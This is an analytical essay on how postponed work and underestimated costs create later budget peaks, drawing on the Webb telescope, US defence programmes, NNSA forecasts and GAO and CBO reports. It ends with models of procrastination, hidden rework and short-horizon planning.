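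The main reason for the shortage was a cooler for one of the four instruments. It had to cool the instrument to 6.7 degrees above absolute zero by pumping helium through about ten metres of pipe from the warm side of the observatory to the cold side. Nobody had flown anything like it. In 2008 the project judged the technology mature after testing a demonstration model, but the model's mechanical design differed from that of the flight version. When Webb passed its critical design review, the team had released only 60 percent of the cooler's drawings, against the 90 percent that GAO considers good practice.

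A key component later performed about 30 percent worse than in the earlier tests. The subcontractor and the NASA laboratory supervising it had less time for this problem because they had been busy with a leaking valve. The subcontract's cost rose by about 120 percent in less than two years. Webb came closest to postponing hard work when it passed a major review with a difficult part unproven, though the evidence suggests that people misjudged the cooler rather than avoided it.

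For six years the larger reserves seemed to work. In December 2017 a GAO director testified that the estimated total cost was still about $8.83 billion, although NASA had just moved the launch to 2019 (Chaplain, 2017). Then, in April 2018, hardware came loose from the sunshield's cover during testing. NASA allowed five and a half months to deal with it, according to GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2019). That June, NASA (2018) set the launch for March 2021 and published the report of an independent board chaired by Young. The board observed that no testing problem on Webb was small, because one minor mistake could take months and tens of millions of dollars to fix.

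Young (2018) told Congress that the 29-month delay had five causes: human errors, embedded problems, lack of experience with parts such as the sunshield, excessive optimism, and the system's complexity. Human errors alone added about $600 million to the cost, according to Popular Science's *Blame loose screws and ‘excessive optimism’ for the latest delay*. In one case, technicians cleaned valves on the spacecraft with the wrong solvent.

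These problems arose in the spacecraft and sunshield half of the observatory, and the project had postponed work on the spacecraft ten years earlier. Young did not list postponed work among the causes, and a technician could use the wrong solvent whenever the work was done. The optimism he did list is closer to the trouble of 2008, when the project also planned as if little would go wrong.

Webb launched in December 2021, 90 months later than its 2009 baseline had scheduled. GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2021) reports total cost growth of 95 percent since that baseline.

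### Other NASA projects

Independent reviewers had twice found that Webb held too little reserve. Chaplain told Congress in 2017 that NASA had not applied the lesson to all its large projects. GAO reported in 2016 and 2017 that NASA's human spaceflight programmes had too little reserve to cover unexpected costs or delays. In November 2017 NASA announced that the programmes' first test flight would be up to 19 months late.

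These programmes included the Space Launch System rocket and the Orion crew capsule. By 2022 the rocket, the capsule and Webb accounted for more than three-quarters of about $12 billion in overruns on NASA's major projects, according to GAO's *NASA* (2022). The total does not show how much came from thin reserves or postponed work.

NASA handled its next large telescope, now called Roman, differently. In 2017 outside reviewers found that the funding NASA expected to provide would force the team to slow down from 2020, delaying the telescope and raising its cost. NASA told the project to simplify the design and keep the cost to $3.2 billion. One option was to drop compatibility with a starshade, a separate craft that would block a star's light so that the telescope could see the planets around it.

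Astronomers lose something in a cut like that, but they know what they are losing, and no later budget has to pay for it. The cut was not enough to keep Roman to its plan, though. The project set its cost and schedule baselines in 2020, and GAO later reported that COVID-19 had raised the cost and lengthened the schedule.

### Weapon programmes that keep their delivery dates

Postponed work can be harder to see in defence programmes than in Webb, because some of it never appears as a separate budget item. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (July 2026) covers 104 of the Defense Department's costliest programmes. Several of them show how postponing work can affect a single programme, which is a separate problem from the build-up of their combined costs.

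The US Navy postponed completing the design of its Constellation-class frigate and started building before the design was stable, which stalled construction. GAO had recommended that the Navy consider finishing the functional and detailed designs before starting the second ship. After years of design trouble, the Navy cut the class from 20 ships to two in November 2025, more than five years into the programme's development. It planned to use $2.0 billion to find other work for the shipyard and to train and keep the yard's workers.

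In 2019 GAO found that the programme building a new ground control system for GPS satellites was not using feedback from the system's operators and had a growing list of unresolved issues, some of which could delay the system or make it unsuitable for use. By late 2025 the programme had lasted more than 13 years and cost over $7 billion, and the Air Force's head of acquisition recommended cancelling it. The department had not decided by March 2026.

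A programme's main delivery date is its initial operational capability, the point at which some units have the system and can operate and maintain it. For the Columbia-class submarine, that date has slipped by six months, but the programme estimates that the shipyard will deliver the first submarine at least 18 months later than contracted. The Navy may have left some margin between the two dates. If not, it will have to make up about a year after the submarine is delivered.

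A programme can also reach its delivery date with something missing. The Air Force declared initial operational capability for its KC-46A refuelling tanker in October 2024, but GAO reports that the programme has yet to reach a separate milestone called "required assets available."

GAO's clearest evidence about difficult work comes from a fast route for prototypes and new equipment, which programmes are supposed to complete within five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes started on this route with several immature technologies. Nine of the programmes that have started this way since 2018 made only limited progress on those technologies, and GAO found that some programmes reached the end of the route without anything troops could use. The difficult technology then has to mature in the next programme. GAO's data don't show whether managers left it until last or worked on it throughout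 and failed.

A programme can keep its delivery date while postponing the work that leads up to it. GAO examined 32 major programmes and found that two had officially delayed their initial operational capability by about a year or more. Another eight had delayed events that normally come before it, such as operational tests, production reviews or the decision to start full production. GAO reported that the Air Force's MH-139A helicopter was among the programmes that put off a key decision. If the delivery date stays fixed, less time is left for the remaining work, as happened with the buoy's sensor.

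GAO concluded that these delivery dates may be too optimistic, partly because many of the programmes had already moved them. This does not show that any particular programme will be late, and some may have had time to spare.

Across the department's major programmes, the average time from start to delivery has risen to just over 12 years. The average leaves out six programmes that have not yet set a new date, most of them after long delays, so GAO expects it to rise further. The 43 programmes that have reached initial operational capability took about 11 years on average.

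The number of programmes that had delayed their official delivery dates by more than a year fell from six in the 2025 assessment to two in the 2026 assessment, which would seem like an improvement to someone who followed only those dates.

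## How costs pile up beyond the five-year defence plan

Several weapon programmes that GAO assessed in 2026 had postponed work. The US Defense Department also has to fit all its programmes into one budget, and the costs that do not fit tend to pile up just after its five-year defence plan ends.

The five-year defence plan is the Future Years Defense Program (FYDP), which sets out the US Department of Defense's forces and spending for the budget year and about four years after it. In the 1980s, members of Congress worried that the FYDP included more programmes than future budgets would pay for, and in 1987 Congress required the department to submit a plan consistent with the President's budget. According to GAO's *Future Years Defense Program* (1994), the requirement was meant to ensure that the Secretary of Defense made the hard decisions needed to fit programmes within the budget.

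The requirement applies only to the years in the plan. If a programme costs too much in year 4, the department can cut it, find money elsewhere, or move some of the cost to year 6, which has no limit.

### What happens when the plan moves forward a year

Suppose the President's budget limits a small defence department to $100 million in each year of its five-year plan, but its programmes need $110 million a year. The table shows the plans the department writes in three successive years, in millions of dollars. Bold figures mark the first year after each plan ends, and brackets mark money already spent.

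| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 | Year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First plan | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | **160** | 110 | 110 |
| Second plan | (100) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | **170** | 110 |
| Third plan | (100) | (100) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | **180** |

In the first plan, the department postpones $10 million from each of the five years, which adds $50 million to the $110 million already needed in year 6. A year later, year 6 is part of the plan and has to fit under the limit, so the department moves $60 million to year 7. The peak stays one year beyond the plan and grows by $10 million a year, even though every plan is within the limit and the department never overspends.

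When the department writes its third plan, it has put off only $20 million of work, $10 million in each of the two years it has completed. The other $50 million of the excess in year 8 is work that it expects to put off later. If its budget rose to $110 million straight away, the peak in year 8 would be $130 million at most. Dropping $10 million a year of programmes would have much the same effect. A projected peak is therefore partly a prediction about decisions not yet made.

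The table assumes that work costs the same whenever the department does it. If postponing work makes it more expensive, as the Webb panel believed, the peak grows faster.

Costs can also rise after year 5 without any postponed work if several programmes reach their most expensive years at the same time. An analyst who sees only the budget totals cannot easily tell this kind of peak from one that consists of postponed work.

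### Excess programmes inside the plan

Planners can also satisfy the limit by understating what programmes will cost. In 1994 members of Congress asked GAO to check the $1.2 trillion FYDP for 1995 to 1999. GAO compared the plan with the President's budget, and the plan's cost and savings assumptions with the department's past record. It concluded that the plan could include more than $150 billion of programmes that the budget would not cover, or about 12 percent of the total.

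| Source of the excess | Amount |
|---|---|
| Reductions that the department had not assigned to any programme | $21.6 billion |
| Savings from closing bases and reforming management that might not fully appear | $32 billion |
| Costs that the plan might understate | About $112 billion |

The unassigned reductions are the firmest part of the figure. The department's programmes cost more than the President's budget allowed, so it subtracted the difference as "undistributed future adjustments" without saying which programmes would be cut. Officials attributed the gap to a last-minute change in inflation forecasts. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses budgets for Congress, doubted this explanation. It calculated that the inflation change would cost about $2 billion in 1996 and about $7.5 billion in 1999, while the department's adjustments fell from $6.4 billion to $3.3 billion.

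The $112 billion is less certain. Nearly $60 billion of it was future cost growth in weapon programmes. GAO assumed that the department's $192 billion of planned purchases would cost 20 percent more than expected, the low end of the growth it had usually seen, and added $20 billion for programmes in development. Another $26 billion depended on Congress giving military and civilian staff the pay rises in existing law, which the administration wanted to hold down. The three amounts add up to about $166 billion, a total that assumes every cost risk came true and none of the savings appeared. Defence officials disputed the method.

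This excess fell within the five-year plan when GAO measured it, but it can become a bow wave. When the real costs come in, the department has to cut programmes or stretch them out, and stretching them moves work past the end of the plan. GAO said it had been reporting the problem since the mid-1980s, and that the department ended up making programme decisions piecemeal to fit each year's money.

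### Programmes that start without enough money

Fourteen years later, GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008) examined how the shortage begins in individual programmes. The department's policy was to put enough money in the FYDP to cover a new programme's first five to six years. GAO tested this on 20 of the department's 95 major programmes. Those 20 accounted for more than a third of the expected cost of all 95. For each, GAO compared the approved cost estimate at the start of development with the money in the FYDP at that time.

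GAO found that over 75 percent of the programmes were not fully funded. Fifteen of the 20 had less money in the FYDP than they needed for the years it covered, and 14 had development schedules that ran past its end. GAO studied five programmes in detail, and the table divides each one's estimated development cost into three parts.

| Programme | In the FYDP at the start | Needed in the same years but missing | Needed after the plan ended |
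|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Strike Fighter (combat aircraft) | 64% | 13% | 23% |
| Multi-mission Maritime Aircraft (patrol aircraft) | 32% | 35% | 33% |
| Global Hawk (surveillance drone) | 31% | 48% | 21% |
| Future Combat System (Army vehicles and network) | 26% | 41% | 33% |
| WIN-T (Army communications) | 21% | 49% | 30% |

The middle column is evidence of a shortage. The Army's Future Combat System had an approved development estimate of about $20 billion in 2003 and needed $13 billion of that by 2007, but the FYDP contained $5 billion. The Army had to find the other $8 billion elsewhere or postpone work. The last column is not evidence of postponement, because a programme that takes eight years to develop will need money after year 5 however well the department plans.

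The real gap was probably bigger. The department's independent cost estimators had expected the system to cost $27 billion, and by the end of 2007 the Army's own estimate had risen to $28 billion. For 19 of the 20 programmes, the independent estimate was higher than the one from the military service that wanted the weapon.

The department usually added money to these programmes in later plans, but their costs had often risen by then. By WIN-T's third year, its estimated cost had grown by 72 percent and its funding was again 26 percent short. To cover such shortages, the department moved money from other programmes, bought fewer weapons, gave up some capabilities or extended schedules. GAO argued that these adjustments hid the true future cost of the department's existing commitments.

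### Projections for the years after the plan

Analysts who want to see the bow wave have to add up the costs in later years themselves. In his 2016 study, Harrison did this for 120 major programmes over 15 years. He combined the President's budget request for 2016 with the department's reports on individual programmes, the 30-year plans for ships and aircraft, and the nuclear warhead agency's long-term plan.

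He projected that yearly funding for the 120 programmes would have to rise 23 percent between 2015 and 2022. The FYDP then ended in 2020, so the peak fell two years after it. Air Force aircraft programmes would nearly double in cost and account for nearly half of the total increase. The Army's major programmes would grow by 28 percent, a much smaller increase in dollars. Navy and Marine Corps funding would stay about flat until the early 2020s and then fall.

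The projection excluded secret programmes and the cost of operating the weapons, and it assumed that nothing would go over budget. Harrison noted that the research institute RAND had found average cost growth of 46 percent in past programmes, so the peak could have been higher than he projected. He also listed ways to reduce it, such as a bigger budget, smaller forces or choosing between programmes.

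CBO's *Long-Term Implications of the 2025 Future Years Defense Program* projects costs for the department's whole budget. Under the department's plan, costs would rise 1.9 percent after inflation between 2025 and 2029, or about 0.5 percent a year. CBO projected that they would then rise about 1.1 percent a year, or 11 percent over the following ten years, to $965 billion in 2039.

This looks like the mechanism in the invented table, but postponed work may not be the main cause. The figures up to 2029 are the department's and the later ones are CBO's, so the change of pace may partly reflect the change of forecaster. The next edition, CBO's *DoD's 2026 Budget Request and Plan for Funding* (2026), attributes growth after 2026 to the costs of wages, services and materials rising faster than general inflation, and higher pay for soldiers is not postponed work.

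Family housing is a clearer example in the same edition, though a tiny one. The department's 2025 plan put housing costs below their historical trend for 2026 to 2030, but CBO projected that they would return to the trend in 2031. This suggests that CBO did not expect the low spending to last.

### The warhead agency's forecast

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy's nuclear warhead agency, is a better test because GAO warned of a bow wave in 2017 and then compared the agency's later estimates with its earlier ones. NNSA has its own five-year version of the FYDP and publishes a 25-year plan.

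In all four editions of the 25-year plan that GAO examined, for fiscal years 2014 to 2017, planned spending jumped just after the fifth year. In the 2014 edition, the agency expected to need $9.3 billion in 2018, the last year of its five-year plan, and $10.5 billion in 2019. In the 2017 edition, it expected to need $10.5 billion in 2021 and $11.3 billion in 2022. The year in which it expected to need $10.5 billion had therefore moved back by two years over three editions.

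NNSA officials told GAO that deferring work was necessary to pay for higher priorities within the five years. For example, the agency had moved four construction projects, for which it had earlier requested $194 million, beyond the five-year window. Officials also said that managers who thought they had too little money tended to request it for years after the fifth, when they assumed budgets would be larger.

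The White House budget office also contributed, because one of its criteria for approving NNSA programmes was whether the work could wait until after the five-year plan. In 2015 the Energy Secretary wrote to the budget office that NNSA needed $5.2 billion more for 2018 to 2021 than the office had approved. A budget official told GAO that most of the programmes in the letter needed more analysis and justification, so part of the $5.2 billion may have been for work that NNSA had not shown it needed.

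For 2022 to 2026, NNSA estimated that it would need $58.4 billion, while the President's budget projected $55.5 billion. The agency still called its plan generally affordable because the budget was above the low end of its cost range, $54.4 billion. GAO considered this optimistic, since nearly everything would have to come in at the low end. It warned that without more money the agency would have to defer work again, to 2027 and later.

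Three years later GAO compared what the agency's successive budgets had estimated for 2021 to 2025. The figures are not adjusted for inflation.

| Budget materials for | Estimate for 2021 | Estimate for 2021–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2017 | $10.5 billion | $56.9 billion |
| Fiscal year 2019 | $12.3 billion | $64.1 billion |
| Fiscal year 2020 | $12.8 billion | $66.1 billion |
| Fiscal year 2021 | $15.6 billion | $81.4 billion |

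The estimate for the same five years had grown by 43 percent. GAO had been right that NNSA would need much more money, but the increase was far larger and came earlier than the 2017 plan had implied. Congress gave NNSA about $12.5 billion for 2020, more than it had expected to need in 2026. NNSA had asked for the money, although GAO had feared it might defer the work again.

The estimates for 2021 to 2025 also rise slowly, from $15.6 billion to $17.0 billion, instead of falling after a peak. The wave was therefore more of a step up to a higher level of spending.

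### Postponed work or new work?

GAO took the 2021 request as a sign that the bow wave had arrived, but the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review may also have raised costs. If the review had added a lot of new work, the higher estimates would be weak evidence of how much work NNSA had postponed.

GAO found that most of the increase between 2020 and 2021 paid for activities that the agency had planned or started before the review. Of the $249 million increase for one group of construction projects, for instance, all but $31 million was for projects due to start construction by 2018. Planning to manufacture plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear warheads, was also well under way in 2017.

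The review accelerated one programme, a replacement warhead called the W87-1. NNSA had expected to spend $363 million on it in 2021 but asked for $541 million. Officials attributed the difference to changes in near-term scope and schedule, and said the programme's total estimated cost had not increased. The extra $178 million is only about 6 percent of the $3.1 billion increase in the agency's budget. Completely new projects also accounted for little of the increase.

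The timing supports the same conclusion. NNSA's 2019 budget, released at the same time as the review, raised the estimate for 2021 to 2025 by about $7 billion. The largest increase, about $15 billion, came two years later. However, the agency may have needed time to price the new work, and the Department of Energy described its 2021 budget as supporting what was necessary to carry out the review.

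But the agency did not necessarily postpone the work it had planned before 2018. NNSA officials said that in earlier years they had often added inflation to the previous budget, whereas for 2021 they worked out what the programmes needed. They also said they understood the costs better as planning progressed. Both reasons for the increase suggest that the old estimates were too low, as Webb's were in 2008.

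If the agency had received none of the $5.2 billion in the Energy Secretary's letter, and all the work had come back in 2021 to 2025 at the same price, that would explain about a fifth of the $24 billion increase. Other deferred work and any extra cost from waiting would add to that share. On this evidence, there was a bow wave and the 2018 review was a minor cause, but underestimated costs probably mattered at least as much as postponement.

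The increase also took money from other programmes. Defence officials told GAO that they had found about $1.6 billion by cutting spending on attack submarines and building upkeep. The President's 2021 budget requested one Virginia-class submarine instead of the two planned a year earlier. The Department of Energy's request for cleaning up contaminated sites fell by $1.2 billion. The submarine and the cleanup work may have become part of bow waves in those programmes.

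### Do the projected peaks arrive?

NNSA got a large increase in its budget request, but many projected peaks never appear in actual spending. Projections like Harrison's assume that the department will keep every programme on its current plan, which it rarely does.

Sometimes the department cancels programmes. Harrison's slides list 18 major programmes that it cancelled during development between 2001 and 2010, after spending $59 billion on them. The most expensive was the Future Combat System, at $18.1 billion. The list also includes two more of the 20 programmes in GAO's 2008 review, a Marine Corps amphibious vehicle and a presidential helicopter. Cancelling these programmes removed all their later costs from the projections.

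The department can also buy less or stretch programmes out. As the cost of the F-22 fighter rose, the Air Force reduced the number it planned to buy from 648 to 183. By the time Harrison presented his study in spring 2016, the next budget had already changed the plans behind it. That budget moved $3.5 billion of funding for a new bomber out of the five-year plan and cut planned purchases of F-35A fighters by 45 over the same period. It also sped up other work, including a new section for submarines.

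A full check on Harrison's 23 percent would compare it with what the department spent on the same 120 programmes up to 2022. The closest evidence, *Stuck in the Cul-de-Sac* (2025) from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, covers the whole department. It found that spending on buying weapons had stayed relatively static since 2012 while spending on developing them rose steadily. That fits a peak that did not arrive on time, at least in purchases, but spending on the largest programmes could still have grown while smaller purchases shrank.

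The same evidence suggests that some of the wave moved instead of disappearing. CNAS reports that many weapons have not yet reached full-scale production, which is usually when a programme needs the most money. If the department still intends to buy them, it has to find that money. In the invented table, dropping $10 million a year of programmes stops the peak from growing, while stretching the programmes only moves the peak to the next year.

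The sceptics are right that a projected peak is a poor forecast of spending, but the warnings were not necessarily false alarms. The department spent $59 billion on weapons that it did not get. Its cuts to a missile-warning satellite programme in 1998 and 1999, made to fund higher priorities, contributed to a two-year delay. The Air Force then changed how it would buy the satellites, and independent estimators calculated that the change would double the programme's cost.

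A flat budget can also come about in different ways. Officials may have seen the peak coming and dropped the least important programmes early, when they had spent little on them, or programmes may have run out of money one by one. To tell which happened, an analyst would have to look at when the department made each cut and how much it had already spent on that programme.

### One-off money since 2025

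In the past two years the department has met its rising costs partly with one-off money. In July 2025 Congress gave it $156 billion through reconciliation, a special budget procedure outside the yearly spending bills, and the department has until September 2029 to commit the money to contracts. Also in 2025, the department published no FYDP, so CBO, which normally starts from the five-year plan, had to base its projections on a single year's request.

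The request for 2026 included $384 billion to develop and buy weapons, 21 percent more than the department had planned a year earlier, after adjusting for inflation. The increase came entirely from one-off money, because the amount in the regular budget was 7.4 percent less than planned. For Navy shipbuilding, the total was 28 percent more than planned, but the amount in the regular budget was 44 percent less.

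CBO concluded that the one-off money was partly replacing the regular budget. This can produce a bow wave even if nobody delays any work. Once the one-off money runs out, the regular shipbuilding budget would have to rise by nearly 80 percent to return to the level in the 2025 plan. CBO treated the money as a one-year increase in its projection, but said it could also be the start of a short build-up or a permanent rise.

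For fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, the administration asked for $1.5 trillion for national defence, about $350 billion of it through reconciliation. This time it published a five-year plan, for 2027 to 2031. At a July panel, recorded in Brookings' *The FY 2027 Defense Budget* (2026), Harrison said that officials had first picked the total and then found programmes to fill it, so they did not have to make hard choices. The department could, for example, buy both older and current fighters while developing the next generation.

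Harrison also thought the department really meant to spend the $350 billion over about five years. He said it might not manage to, because it was already hurrying to commit the 2025 money by the end of September 2026 to avoid an automatic cut to whatever was left. If it commits the new money just as quickly, the drop afterwards will come sooner.

CBO estimates that the President's proposals would add $2.4 trillion to spending from annual defence appropriations over 2027 to 2036, on top of the reconciliation money. The Navy's new shipbuilding plan alone would cost about $54 billion a year, according to a CBO estimate that Ceder (2026) reported in November in *Navy’s 2027 shipbuilding plan would cost $54B a year, federal agency says*. Nuclear weapons spending in the Pentagon's budget, which is separate from NNSA's, would reach $71.4 billion in 2027 if Congress approves the request. Liang (2026)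 calculated in *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request* that this is 15 percent more than the department proposed a year earlier.

Congress is unlikely to approve the full request. In November, Sharp (2026) expected the final budget to fall short of it, and recommended in *Plan B for Defense Hawks* a total of $1.05 trillion or $1.11 trillion with no reconciliation money. The Senate Appropriations Committee proposed about $1.07 trillion for the Defense Department bill. The committee wrote in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that progress on munitions, shipbuilding and other priorities needed steady yearly increases, and that one-off payments alone would not achieve it. The bill moves nearly $69 billion that the administration had requested as one-off money into the yearly budget, according to *Defense, 2027* by the committee's Republicans.

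That would make funding more secure for some programmes, but it leaves most of the $350 billion without a source. Harrison said that high-priority programmes were in both the regular budget and the one-off request, and that the department had not explained what it would keep if it got less. The department will have to drop whatever Congress leaves out, fit it into the later years of the 2027–31 plan, or defer it beyond 2031.

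## Why planners who replan keep postponing

Webb's managers, the nuclear warhead agency and the military services all moved work out of the period they had to account for, usually for ordinary reasons. Some of those reasons come from how organisations divide money and blame. But a planner who makes a new plan every period can keep postponing a task even without such pressure, because the same calculation favours delay each time.

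### Yearly limits and low estimates

Yearly spending limits give managers the simplest motive to postpone work. Moving work to the next year, as Webb's managers did, keeps a manager within the current limit, and the extra cost falls in a later year, when somebody else may be in charge.

Competition for approval matters earlier, before a programme has a budget to overspend. In a 2008 review, GAO found that most of the weapon programmes it examined were short of money from the start. It traced the shortage partly to the way the military services compete for funds. The services have to fit all their programmes under a limit from the White House budget office, so they care a great deal about whether a programme looks affordable, and they produce estimates that fit the money available. A programme often gets its first money in the five-year plan before anyone has approved a cost estimate for it,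 so the estimators already have a number to match. Officials also want to start early, because an existing programme attracts money and support more easily than a proposal.

Suppose two services each propose a radio that will really cost $100 million, and the department can pay for only one. If one service estimates $100 million and the other $70 million, the second will probably win. The missing $30 million appears after approval, when the programme is harder to cancel. According to GAO, different organisations decide what the department needs and what it will pay for, which makes it hard to hold any one person responsible for refusing a programme.

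Low estimates can also be honest mistakes. The Air Force estimated that developing its Global Hawk drone would cost $905 million, and the department's independent estimators put it at $992 million. By the end of 2007 the figure was $3.5 billion, largely because the Air Force had found it needed a bigger aircraft with unproven technology. The Army's WIN-T communications system looks more like wishful estimating. The Army first put development at $338 million, partly by assuming it could buy the radios commercially, while the independent estimate was $807 million. The Army raised its figure to match before the programme won approval, but the cost still reached about $2.1 billion, so the independent estimate had also missed most of the growth.

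In a 2005 GAO survey, many programme managers named competition for funding as a key obstacle. "There is no such thing as funding stability in DOD," one wrote. Their answers are good evidence that the pressure exists, but they don't show how much of any low estimate is due to it.

### Staff who hide known rework

People can also postpone work by not telling anyone about it. Ford and Sterman (2003), in *Overcoming the 90% Syndrome*, studied a pattern common in software, construction and chip design, in which a project reaches about 90 percent complete on schedule, stalls, and takes about twice as long as planned. In one of their cases, a US semiconductor company planned to develop a chip, which they call Python, in 39 weeks. Progress stayed close to schedule until week 20, but the project was only 73 percent complete at the 39-week deadline. Weekly progress then halved, and the team finished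 in week 69.

Ford and Sterman built a computer simulation of such a project. Each project phase, such as product definition, design or prototype testing, has a stock of tasks. The simulated staff complete a task and then check it. If they find no error, they approve the task and release it to the next phase, which builds on it. If they find an error, they agree on a fix, redo the task and check it again. They miss some errors, which staff in a later phase may find and send back after other people have built on the faulty work.

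The phases overlap, and Ford and Sterman assumed that checking gets worse as the overlap grows, because people are working from specifications that are still changing. They also assumed ample staff, to see whether the flow of work could cause the stall without a staff shortage. They took many of the model's numbers from interviews and company records, and the simulated project stalled much as Python had.

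Ford and Sterman's companion article, *The Liar's Club* (2003), adds concealment. The title is what people at a major defence contractor called the weekly meeting of team leaders, because everyone at it kept quiet about being behind schedule. In the simulation, staff who find an error can hide it by approving the faulty task. The task then counts as finished in every progress report, and the rework moves to whichever later phase discovers the fault. The table compares two runs of the Python project. In the second, staff in the definition, design and prototyping phases hide every error they find.

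| | Nothing hidden | All known errors hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Finish (39 weeks planned) | About week 62 | About week 77 |
| Total work, including rework | 134% of project scope | 200% of project scope |
| Errors left in the finished product | Under 1% of scope | 6.8% of scope |

For most of the original schedule, the project with hidden errors appears to be ahead of the one without concealment. Its reported progress later goes backwards for ten weeks, as testing turns up errors that people in other phases had hidden. Concealment accounts for only 15 of the 38 weeks of delay. The project without concealment is also about 23 weeks late, because people find some errors late even when they hide nothing, and the original schedule allowed no time for rework.

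Ford and Sterman describe each team leader's choice as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the others but all do badly if everyone does. Betrayal here means telling management about the problems. If everyone keeps quiet, the schedule stands and nobody is blamed for now. A leader who exposes another team's problems gains time to fix her own while the other team takes the blame. If everyone talks, management is angry with all of them. Outsiders want the players to cooperate in most such games, but here cooperation harms the project. The teams will probably keep quiet, because the same engineers work together for years and can retaliate.

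There are duller motives too. Engineers at one electronics company delayed reporting problems to avoid the paperwork for a design change.

The interviews are decent evidence that staff in several companies hid rework. The size of the effect is less certain. To fit the Python project, Ford and Sterman assumed that staff in the three early phases hid half of the errors they found. This was an estimate, and they wrote that the real share is often higher. They also assumed that the final test phase catches every error it could, which real testers don't manage. The simulation is therefore most useful for showing that a plausible amount of hiding could produce the stall, alongside other causes that involve no hiding.

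### Present bias

A single planner with a single task can keep postponing it, even without managers, rivals or yearly limits. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) retells a story from the economist George Akerlof's *Procrastination and Obedience* (1991). Akerlof had a parcel to send, but every day something else seemed more pressing, and he resolved to send it the next day. It went out months later, when a friend offered to include it in a larger shipment.

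Planners who replan keep postponing because of what economists call present bias, the tendency to give immediate costs and benefits extra weight relative to those at any later time. Suppose a task costs 10, each period of delay costs 1, and the planner weighs present costs 1.2 times as heavily as later ones. The planner can act in any period from 0, the present, to the deadline in period 20.

Acting now feels like 10 × 1.2 = 12. Waiting feels like 1.2 + 10 = 11.2, because the planner bears the delay cost now and expects to do the task next period. So the planner waits, and in period 1 it repeats the calculation.

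| Period | Acting now feels like | Waiting one period feels like | Real total if it acts now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 11.2 | 10 |
| 1 | 12 | 11.2 | 11 |
| 2 | 12 | 11.2 | 12 |
| … | 12 | 11.2 | … |
| 19 | 12 | 11.2 | 29 |
| 20 | 12 | Not possible | 30 |

The planner spends 30 on a task it could have done for 10. Each decision to postpone wastes only 1, so none looks terrible. Akerlof's general point was that small losses like these can add up to a large one.

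A planner with bias *b* facing a task cost *c* and a delay cost *x* waits whenever *bx* + *c* is less than *bc*. With these costs, any bias above about 1.11 makes the planner wait. The planner's estimates are correct throughout, and the task does not change from one period to the next.

The result depends on the assumption that the planner expects, in every period, to act in the next one and never learns from having been wrong. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, call such a person naive and compare her with a sophisticated person, who has the same bias but knows that she will have it tomorrow too.

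A sophisticated planner can work backwards from the deadline. In period 20 it has to act. In period 19 it would wait, because 11.2 is less than 12. In period 18 it knows that if it waits now it will wait again in period 19, so waiting feels like 1.2 + 1 + 10 = 12.2. That is more than 12, so it acts. The pattern repeats back to the start, and the planner would act in any even-numbered period. It therefore acts in period 0, for a total of 10. With a deadline in period 21 it would wait once, for a total of 11. O'Donoghue and Rabin proved that when the cost of a task is immediate, a small bias can do severe harm only to naive people.

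O'Donoghue and Rabin conclude that most people are partly naive about their future self-control and partly aware of its limits. People join Christmas savings clubs and check into alcohol clinics to limit their own future choices, which a fully naive person would see no need to do. But people also predict again and again that they will have the willpower tomorrow.

The assumption of a fixed bias also matters. Gravin and colleagues (2016), in *Procrastination with Variable Present Bias*, point out that models with a fixed bias predict people will either follow the best plan or put the task off indefinitely. They instead let the bias vary at random from period to period. Suppose the planner in the table has a bias of 1.2 in half of the periods and none in the other half. It will act in the first unbiased period, so on average it waits once and its cost is about 11. In their model, the worst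 case can be mild or disastrous, depending on how the bias varies.

Economists have also disputed whether bias is the right explanation for delay. Anderson and Block (1995), in *Procrastination, Obedience, and Public Policy*, defended the usual assumption that people pursue their long-run interests but make mistakes because information is costly. Taubinsky, in a Harvard dissertation, modelled people who simply forget, and confirmed the model's predictions in two experiments that varied reminders and payoffs. Forgetting does not explain Akerlof's delay with his parcel, however, because he thought about it every day.

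The argument so far is about individuals, but projects belong to organisations. A yearly spending limit can make an organisation behave as if it had the bias, even if nobody in it does. A manager who has run out of this year's money might give up $1.20 next year for another dollar today. A dollar of cost this year then counts 1.2 times as much for her as one next year, so the sums in the table apply. If she expects next year's limit to be looser and it turns out to be just as tight, as happened to some managers at the warhead agency, she also makes the naive planner's mistake.

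### Planning over a short window

An unbiased planner can make the same mistake if it looks only a few periods ahead. Suppose the costs are still 10 for the task and 1 for each period of delay, but the planner weighs every period equally and plans over only three periods. The second column of the table shows each plan's cost over those three periods.

| Plan | Cost inside the window | Cost with a charge of 8 for an unfinished task |
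|---|---|---|
| Do the task now | 10 | 10 |
| Do it next period | 11 | 11 |
| Do it in the third period | 12 | 12 |
| Leave it undone | 3 | 11 |

Leaving the task undone is by far the cheapest plan, so the planner carries out its first step, which is to wait. Then the window moves forward one period and the planner gets the same table again. If there is a deadline in period 20, it enters the window in period 18 and the planner acts immediately, for a total cost of 28. Without a deadline the planner never acts, and after 100 periods waiting has cost 100, compared with 10 for doing the task.

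A longer window would solve the problem. The planner postpones whenever the delay cost over the whole window is less than the cost of the task, so here it needs a window of at least 11 periods. The other solution is to add a charge for work the plan leaves unfinished. Any charge above 7 makes leaving the task undone cost more than 10, so the planner does the task straight away, as the last column shows for a charge of 8.

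Control engineers use the same remedy. In receding-horizon control, also called model predictive control, a computer that runs something like a chemical plant plans over a short window, carries out the first step, measures the result and plans again. Engineers often add a terminal cost, which depends on the plant's state at the end of the window and stands for the cost of everything afterwards. If the terminal cost equals the true cost of finishing from that state, the first step of the short plan is also the best first step in the long run. In the example the true cost is 10, so leaving the task undone costs 13.

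The charge doesn't have to be exact, but it has to be high enough. A planner who hopes the task will cost only 6 later, perhaps because somebody will invent a better method, gets 3 + 6 = 9 and waits. The hope might be well founded, but if it isn't, the planner will keep waiting for as long as the hope lasts.

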